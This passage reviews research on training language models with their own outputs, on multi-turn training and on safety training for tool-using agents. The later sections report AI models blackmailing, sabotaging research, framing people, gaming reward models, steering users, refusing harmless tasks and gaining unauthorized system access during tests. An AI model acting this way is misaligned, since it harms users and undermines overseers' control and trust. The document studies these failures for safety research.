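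Training on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmless, made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters more resistant to manipulation, especially by types of prompts not used in training. Zhang and colleagues report that the models kept their mathematical skill and did not refuse more harmless requests. One comparison method also used reinforcement learning but started from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings, so using fresh mistakes probably contributed to the advantage over that method. Training can only use mistakes that the guard detects, so it might miss reasoning that is deceptive but doesn't look dangerous.

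Other researchers have applied on-policy distillation to safety. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher is the student itself with a written safety policy in its prompt, and the paper gives exposure bias as the reason for training on the student's own replies. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the teacher had learned safe behavior during pretraining, and distillation made the student safer when it trained on its own text than when it trained on the teacher's. Training on the teacher's text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would.

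The teacher's limits also affect this kind of training. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that the training fails differently on safety than on tasks with checkable answers, and it first adjusts the teacher so that the student's replies lose less variety as they become safer. The student most needs to learn to change course in replies that begin unsafely, but according to *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher's guidance on the later tokens of those replies collapses, even though the teacher has instructions to refuse.

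## Experiments that train on whole conversations

Training on single replies can make a model worse at revising an answer that a user rejects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, measured the share of models' successive answers to a problem that were new, before and after single-turn reinforcement learning. The share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters, from 57.6% to 51.7% in one with 7 billion and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. These models were trained with different algorithms, so the figures don't show that single-turn training harms smaller models more.

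Single-turn training concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y) and ignores the user's feedback, two attempts match with probability Σ q(y)². With four equally likely answers, that is 25%. If training raises one answer to 90%, the probability of a match is at least 81%. This helps when the favored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model is likely to repeat it after the user's feedback, and single-turn training does not penalize the repetition.

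When a model the team trained got a problem wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. That figure somewhat overstates how often the model repeats itself, because varying its answers would have given it more chances to get one right, which would have excluded the problem from the count.

### Practice at trying again

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at each training problem and added "Try Again" after every wrong answer. They gave smaller rewards for later correct answers and penalized repeated answers. In five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of similar math problems solved within five attempts by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points over single-turn training. The paper's headline gain of up to 14% is measured against a single-turn baseline that made five independent attempts without feedback,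 but when models trained with one turn and models trained with five turns were both given five turns at test time, the best result improved by just over 6%.

Single-turn training on math also lowered Qwen2.5-3B's success rate over five attempts on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 75.2% to 66.8%, while multi-turn training raised it to 85.2%. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would always succeed by the fourth attempt. The improvement may therefore come from less repetition rather than better reasoning.

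The remedy changes both the model's inputs and its reward, but one comparison comes closer to separating their effects. With five attempts in every case, training and testing with the feedback message raised peak success by more than 8% over leaving the message blank. Including the message only in training also helped, so the model had learned something from it that carried over to tests without it.

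### New conversations for every round

Real users respond to what the model wrote, unlike a fixed message such as "Try Again". Training on recorded conversations therefore leads to the covariate shift that *Regressing the Relative Future* describes. For example, if the starting model planned trips without asking about the budget, the recordings don't include the conversations the model will have once it learns to ask.

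The paper's method, REFUEL, therefore generates new conversations in each round of training. Like DAgger, it collects situations that the current model gets into, but it uses scores instead of an expert's labels. Llama-3.1-70B plays the user, and Llama-3-8B is the model being trained. After the two models finish a conversation, the 8B model writes a second reply at a randomly chosen turn, and they continue from there to the end. A reward model then scores both complete conversations.

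Let s be the shared history, y and y′ the two replies, and r and r′ the scores of the conversations they led to. The difference r − r′ estimates how much better y was, including its effect on everything that followed. Training fits the change in the model's log-probabilities to that difference:

(1/η) × [ log( p_new(y | s) / p_old(y | s) ) − log( p_new(y′ | s) / p_old(y′ | s) ) ] ≈ r − r′

The constant η controls how far the model moves in one round. With η = 1 and scores of 0.8 for y and 0.5 for y′, training aims to multiply the odds of y against y′ by e^0.3, about 1.35. Any one pair is noisy because the simulated user might have reacted differently, but the estimate is right on average.

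The paper also tests versions that have only one of REFUEL's two changes and use the same kind of update. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's replies to those of the untrained 8B model, on 500 test prompts.

| Training histories | Replies trained | First reply | Fifth reply | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded | Any turn, scored by the whole conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
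| New | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| New (REFUEL) | Any turn, scored by the whole conversation | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-70B | None | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Few studies separate the input gap from the reward gap this clearly. Each change alone added about 2.7 points to the average, and both together added 5.1. New histories mattered more by the fifth reply but made the first reply somewhat worse.

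However, the new histories also gave the model practice with the simulated user used in the test. A second experiment avoided this by using fixed user questions from existing dialogues, so that only the model's replies differed. On Anthropic's dialogues, new histories raised the win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% when training covered only the last reply, and from 78.6% to 82.8% when it covered every turn.

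The trained 8B model beat the 70B model only on the fourth and fifth replies (57.2% to 53.0% on the fourth). With 500 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference at best. The 70B model was better on average, despite having no training on this task.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also scored replies by simulating the rest of the conversation, and then tested the result on people. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal that the assistant could not see. The value of a reply was the average, over several simulated continuations, of

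task success − length penalty + engagement

The task success score compares the final document, program or answer with a fixed reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote a program that also lowercased the text and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked which tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge that rated single replies preferred the program, but the questions scored higher when the rest of the conversation was simulated, because they led to a correct program.

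Wu and colleagues report that their training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best alternative, which was the same Llama-3.1-8B model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. The absolute gains were small. One version of the trained model raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of hard math problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5%. On document writing, applying the same reward components to the current reply alone worked less well than including simulated future turns, so the simulation helped beyond the choice of reward.

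The study with people gives stronger support. Each of 201 participants wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Participants who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of the trained model rose.

Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. It also asked unnecessary questions in a separate question-answering test, seeking clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10% for the untrained model. On ambiguous questions, the rate rose from 16% to 53%.

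### Using single-turn answers as anchors

Asking a question early doesn't help once the model has given a wrong answer and the user has corrected it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models for this situation in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They had GPT-4o examine failed conversations about problems the model could usually solve from a single complete prompt, and it traced 70–90% of the failures to the model's earlier replies. Final replies resembled the preceding ones about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones, so the models kept their old reasoning whether or not it was sound.

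The training uses conversations in which the model does worse than it would with a complete prompt. It rewards the final reply for being correct and adds a smaller reward for resembling what the original model would write if it had all the information at once. For a reply of T tokens m₁, …, m_T, this anchor reward is

( Πₜ p_ref(mₜ | complete prompt, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁) )^(1/T)

where p_ref is the original model's probability, and the exponent stops longer replies from scoring lower just because of their length. In the snowball problem from Laban and Hayashi's study, a reply that kept the old answer of three hours would score poorly here, because a model that had known about the melting from the start would be unlikely to write it.

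The table shows average accuracy for four models on three tests: math and code problems that arrive in pieces, and math problems whose figures the user corrects.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correctness | With anchor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 47.3% | 49.8% |

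Ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations produced most of the improvement in every model, and the anchors added between 1.7 and 5.3 points. Training on the anchor reward alone did about as well as the full method, so it could be useful where no program can check the answers.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on math problems given in pieces rose from 44.3% to 65.4%, while accuracy on complete prompts fell from 78.2% to 75.4%. The model had therefore become better at using its existing math ability in a conversation, not better at math itself. This is good evidence that much of the 39% drop Laban and Hayashi found comes from a gap that training can narrow. In the same test, CollabLLM's training did not improve accuracy on these problems.

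An anchor can only pass on what the model already does well in a single reply. It might help a chatbot that corrects a false claim about a medicine in its first reply but accepts the claim after ten friendly exchanges, although Chen and colleagues trained only on math. If the model flattered users from its first reply, the anchor would preserve the flattery.

### A faulty reward in longer conversations

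Training on whole conversations doesn't fix a flawed reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling model with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. In single-turn training, the reward kept rising, but the model's score on an outside test of counseling peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly, such as beginning replies with "Okay", which grew from almost none of its replies to about 60%.

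Longer conversations could plausibly have helped, because a reward model given a conversation in which every earlier reply starts with "Okay" might score another such reply lower. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The outside score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Some of the earlier bad habits recurred, such as packing several questions into one or offering the patient a choice of options.

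The experiment put the model's own replies into its training histories, but the reward was still the average of scores for individual replies and did not measure how the patient was doing by the end. It shows that closing the input gap is not enough to stop the model from exploiting the reward, but it did not test whether a reward for the outcome of the whole conversation would have been harder to exploit. Changing the reward did help. Every five steps, another model looked for new habits in the highly rated replies and wrote penalties for them, which kept the outside score high in both kinds of training. The experiment covers only counseling, and the habits were more stylistic than deceptive.

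### Simulated users and real ones

REFUEL, CollabLLM and the counseling experiment all trained models on conversations with simulated users, which replaces one gap with another, the difference between simulated and real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this new gap in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same reward and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had sent to ChatGPT.

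In the study, 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. The average scores out of 100 show that tests with the role-playing simulator would have hidden this difference.

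| Assistant | With role-playing simulator | With fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A similar comparison used a role-playing simulator that started from real opening messages. The gap between the two assistants widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, which Suh and colleagues compare to compounding error. A more capable role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced better assistants.

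CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet people preferred the result. Its assistant was larger and was trained specifically on document editing. The method of comparison may matter too, because Suh and colleagues' participants judged one reply at a time, which can undervalue a question that helps only two turns later. CollabLLM's participants also rated the finished document and the whole interaction.

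*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* shows how simulated users differ from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play airline or shop customers, all dealing with the same GPT-5.2 agent. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's total and 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

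Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Models fine-tuned to imitate users also did poorly, apparently because they had trouble following the detailed instructions for each customer. Suh and colleagues' success with fine-tuning may therefore not extend beyond open-ended chat.

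*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favorable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Evaluation is easier than training, though, because a simulator that is too generous to every assistant can still rank them correctly, while an assistant in training can learn to exploit the generosity. This problem is more pressing for the simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which are trained to rate the assistant after each turn as well as to write the user's messages. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did, and expressed more willingness to use it again.

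### Steering the user

Training on whole conversations rewards a model for its influence on what the user says next. The model can improve its later scores by helping the user more, but also by making the user easier to satisfy, for example by talking them out of a difficult request.

Whether this raises the model's score depends on how the reward is defined. In CollabLLM, the reference for task success is fixed before the conversation starts, so persuading the simulated user to settle for something else would usually lower the score. The engagement rating has no such reference. On document writing, one version of the trained model scored 92 out of 100 for engagement, double the untrained model's 46, while the similarity of its documents to the reference rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. The model could have raised engagement by asking good questions or by drawing people into longer conversations.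 The participants finished sooner, which is evidence against the second explanation.

Participants' ratings and times can't show whether the assistant changed what they wanted to write. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which could describe either good advice or steering. A reward based on users' approval would be riskier, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Scoring whole conversations could reinforce flattery further by crediting an early compliment with the approval that follows it. More realistic simulators would not remove this risk, since a model that learns to influence a realistic simulated user is more likely to influence real people too.

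Researchers could test for steering by training two assistants on the same reward, applied to the current reply for one and to the rest of the conversation for the other. Wu and colleagues have already trained such a pair. Researchers would also need to ask people what they want and believe before and after the conversation.

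## Experiments that extend safety training to tool use

Models refuse less when they act as agents, and a lack of safety training with tools may be the reason. Only an experiment that changes a model's training can show whether it is. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes how Anthropic changed training to find out why Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in the company's fictional office scenario and how to prevent it.

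### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

Anthropic started with three possible explanations:

1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.
2. Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
3. Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

Anthropic now thinks the gap in coverage was largely responsible. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all the training to avoid harm used chats without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But the blackmail scenario reads like the opening of a dramatic story. According to Anthropic, the model continued the story the way it expected an AI to act based on its pretraining data, and that expectation probably came from science fiction, where many AIs behave badly.

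In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The weights and the situation were the same, so safety training must have been partly tied to a character called Claude. This also supports the role-play explanation of the blackmail results, since the model in that scenario was called Alex.

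If pretraining habits caused the misbehavior, changing those habits should reduce it. The researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They then gave the same general chat training to this model and to a copy that had not been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

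More chat training would probably not have been enough. Anthropic reports in its shorter account of the work that a scaled-down version of its safety training reduced a small model's misbehavior only slightly, and that the improvement stopped early.

These results are good evidence that pretraining habits contributed and that chat training had failed to remove them. They are weaker evidence against the other two explanations, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. For example, good stories might offset a bad reward. Anthropic's main argument against the alternatives is that models became better behaved during reinforcement learning, even without the stories. But the reinforcement learning in that experiment used exercises about avoiding harm, so the result is evidence against a badly designed safety reward as the cause. It provides little evidence about side effects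 of training on coding or other tasks.

Some evidence also points to a faulty reward. When Anthropic used its RLHF reward model to choose good examples for training, those examples helped even less than ones chosen by a language model that checked whether the AI had behaved well. Anthropic believes the reward model did not reliably recognize good behavior in such scenarios. Adding tools to the exercises while keeping the same reward might therefore have reinforced some of the wrong behavior. The reward model may have been unreliable because its own training also included few examples of tool use.

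### Good conduct and good reasons

Anthropic used three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, to measure the effect of different training examples. In these scenarios, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Anthropic had pretrained this model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included Anthropic's description of it.

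The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

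The team then added instructions to the prompt the model used when writing the example responses, such as to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. The new responses made the same choice but more often explained the ethics behind it. In one, an AI competing with another system refused to falsify performance data, said the measure was unfair and decided to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate of misaligned choices to about 3%.

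A third kind of training used ordinary chats in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses that can act without human approval. Attacks move faster than the staff can respond, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number because the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. It suggests investigating the earlier failure and letting the system take only easily reversible steps on its own.

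| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of test-like scenarios with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a test-like set 28 times its size. The quality of the advice depended mainly on having Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrite its draft answer to fit the constitution better. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, barely better than with no added training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

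Anthropic concludes that reasons matter more than actions. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference between the test-like sets, because a similar difference appeared when each set had 8,000 transcripts. But the responses that included ethical reasoning may also have been better in other ways, and Anthropic did not test the effect of the reasoning separately from overall quality.

The 15% result also qualifies the case for on-policy training, because the model learned little from its own unassisted responses. A model trained on its own best answers cannot easily learn to give reasons that those answers lack. In the DAgger-style experiments, the model's own text was useful as a history to respond to, but a better source supplied the response.

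### Tools that the model never needs

Another experiment kept the requests used in chat training but changed the context around them. The original exercises usually had a harmful request, or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for answering, and a person was always in the conversation.

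Training on a mix of the original and altered exercises made the model improve faster on the honeypots. Anthropic describes the size of this effect inconsistently. In the introduction to *Teaching Claude Why*, it says the altered exercises "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in the results section it calls the improvement "small but significant". The second description fits the experiment better because it refers to how fast the model improved.

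This experiment is the closest Anthropic came to changing only the input gap. The users' requests stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the changes to the tools and system prompts. But both changed together, and the more varied prompts may account for much of the improvement. The exercises also gave the model no practice in choosing a safe action and dealing with its result. Training with real tool calls might have helped more, or might have taught the model to be careful only in the kinds of tasks the training covered.

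### Whether training has to match the test

These experiments suggest that training conditions don't have to closely match the conditions of use. The advice contained no threatened AI and no opportunity for blackmail, yet training on it prevented most misbehavior in the honeypots. Training on test-like scenarios also improved the honeypot scores, but it did not reduce misbehavior in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits.

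Released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

One reason is that different rules can produce the same good behavior in training. A model that has learned "don't use an executive's affair against him" and one that has learned "don't coerce people" would both pass the blackmail test. If all the training scenarios resemble that test, training does little to favor the broader rule. The advice excludes some narrow rules because it doesn't involve an AI under threat. The imitation-learning car that relied on its dashboard light had learned a similarly narrow rule.

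A difference between training and use therefore causes misbehavior only if the model's learned behavior depends on that difference. Developers can prevent this by training the model under the conditions in which it will be used, or by teaching it a rule that works in both settings. Teaching a rule doesn't require developers to foresee every setting, and it keeps the test useful. If they instead train on scenarios like those in the test, a good score may only mean that the model has learned to handle that test, or to recognize it.

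But the results don't show that unfamiliar training scenarios are better in themselves, because the advice had also been rewritten. Without rewriting, advice left the rate at 19%, while test-like scenarios with reasons brought it down to 3%. The responses in these two sets were written in roughly similar ways, using prompts with extra ethical instructions, so the closer match to the test may have been an advantage. However, the instructions differed, and the test-like set was about ten times larger. Anthropic does not report an experiment that applies the same rewriting to responses in test-like scenarios.

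Matching training conditions to deployment may also matter more for skills than for values. Training on good advice about a power grid might teach a model to respect human decisions, but probably not to remember a restriction after hours of work. OpenAI reported progress from training that skill directly.

### Teaching refusals on agent tasks

Most other research has taken the direct approach of adding harmful agent tasks to training and showing the model how to refuse them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentAlign* because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of harmful requests for information, but only 18% and 9%, respectively, of harmful tasks that required tools. The two sets of requests differed in more than tool use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, but it agrees with the matched studies.

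To generate training tasks, Zhang and colleagues had a language model propose 240 patterns of one to five actions, such as searching the web, downloading a file and running it, that could serve a harmful purpose. They built simulated tools for each action, and a model turned the patterns into specific harmful requests. The same patterns also produced harmless requests, including some that looked suspicious but had a legitimate purpose, such as security testing. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless tasks. Including some examples from other public datasets, the collection contained 18,749 items.

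The table shows how three small models did on AgentHarm before and after training on this collection. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

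The models needed both harmful and harmless requests in the training data to learn which ones to refuse. For Qwen, removing the harmful requests eliminated most of the safety gain. Removing the harmless requests lowered its score on harmless tasks to about 35% and made it refuse more of them.

Telling Ministral to refuse harmful requests had little effect before training, raising its refusal rate from 0% to 0.6%. After training, the same instruction raised the rate from 79.5% to 88.6%, but the model then also refused 18.2% of harmless tasks.

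These gains are much larger than the one Anthropic got from its first set of test-like examples, but the two problems differ. AgentHarm's requests are openly harmful, so a model can refuse them at the start. In Anthropic's honeypots, the assigned work is legitimate, but while doing it the model discovers a harmful method that it must reject. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on an equal number of chat refusals, so their study cannot show how much of the gain depended on using agent tasks.

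In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their training data contained 2,199 successful runs on ordinary tasks, 460 runs in which the agent avoided a hazard such as a fake website and still finished the task, and 81 runs in which it refused a harmful request or a task with no safe way to finish. The table shows how each kind of data affected a model with 9 billion parameters when the number of training steps was held equal. The safety test uses user instructions that look harmless but would cause harm if carried out.

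| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Like the safety test, the runs with hazards paired a harmless instruction with a dangerous situation, but they helped far less than 81 refusals did. As in Anthropic's experiments, the examples that looked most like the test were not the most effective.

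The test counts harm as avoided whether the agent finds a safe route, refuses or simply fails. The agent may therefore have learned from the refusals to stop more often without learning to recognize danger very well. It still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. But when Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard runs with more refusals, harm avoidance barely changed and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 43.2%.

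### How harmless agent training weakens refusals

Training a model to use tools can also make it less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples of completing tasks by browsing the web or writing code. They then tested how often each model completed or refused harmful browsing or coding tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
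|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Web | GLM-4 9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Web | Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Code | GLM-4 9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Code | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All the models completed more harmful tasks after training, but part of this increase came from greater skill. Qwen, for example, refused more harmful web tasks than before and still completed four times as many, presumably because it had got better at using websites. Refusal rates are better evidence of a change in safety. They fell in six of the eight cases, and in four of those they fell by more than half.

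Fine-tuning may do most of its damage in the first few words of a response, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave a much higher probability to openings that start carrying out the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task. The model could therefore still refuse, but was less likely to begin a refusal on its own. The forced opening also cut its success on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%, and it raised refusals on harmful code tasks only to 11.1%.

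The team then searched automatically for openings that preserved both safety and usefulness. The best ones raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on code tasks, and lowered performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%. They reduce the unsafe behavior without changing the training that caused it.

The finding matters for Anthropic's diagnosis because it is an example of the second explanation, in which training for ability weakens safety as a side effect. It shows that a developer can make a model less safe while filling a gap in its experience with tools. Safety therefore depends on what the training examples teach about when to stop, as well as on whether they include tools. The finding doesn't show that this happened to Claude 4, because Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on narrow data, whereas a company can combine task training with safety training.

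### Persistence and wider evidence

Reinforcement learning on tasks could erase safety that a model gained earlier in training. Anthropic compared four versions of a small model, and those that started out better behaved remained so, but the experiment used only exercises about avoiding harm. In a more demanding test, Kang and colleagues rewarded their agent only for completing ordinary tasks, and its rate of avoiding harm fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Their reinforcement learning used 961 tasks, far fewer than a large company might use.

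A later Anthropic project, in which Claude searched for training methods by itself, provides further evidence that small sets of examples can have broad effects. Claude Sonnet 5 found about 2,000 examples that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 most of the way to the released model's scores on alignment tests. The wider project covered ten kinds of misbehavior, and its best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during its search. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

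Outside Anthropic, the evidence is mixed. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behavior on many other tests. They succeeded with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suggest that their synthetic training data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If data quality is the reason, the result is consistent with the large effect of Anthropic's rewriting step. Other developers might therefore not get the same results by following the general recipe.

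Anthropic's interpretability team is more cautious about generalization than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* also reports a sign of this. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The advice experiment shows that training can generalize broadly, but one success doesn't establish how often it does.

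Anthropic ran its controlled experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models, which are several generations old. It applied the methods to every model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but it also changed other parts of their training. The honeypots cover only three kinds of misconduct. Newer Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributed these incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had deliberately removed some safeguards for those tests, but a perfect score on the blackmail scenario still had not ruled out harmful behavior by agents in other settings.
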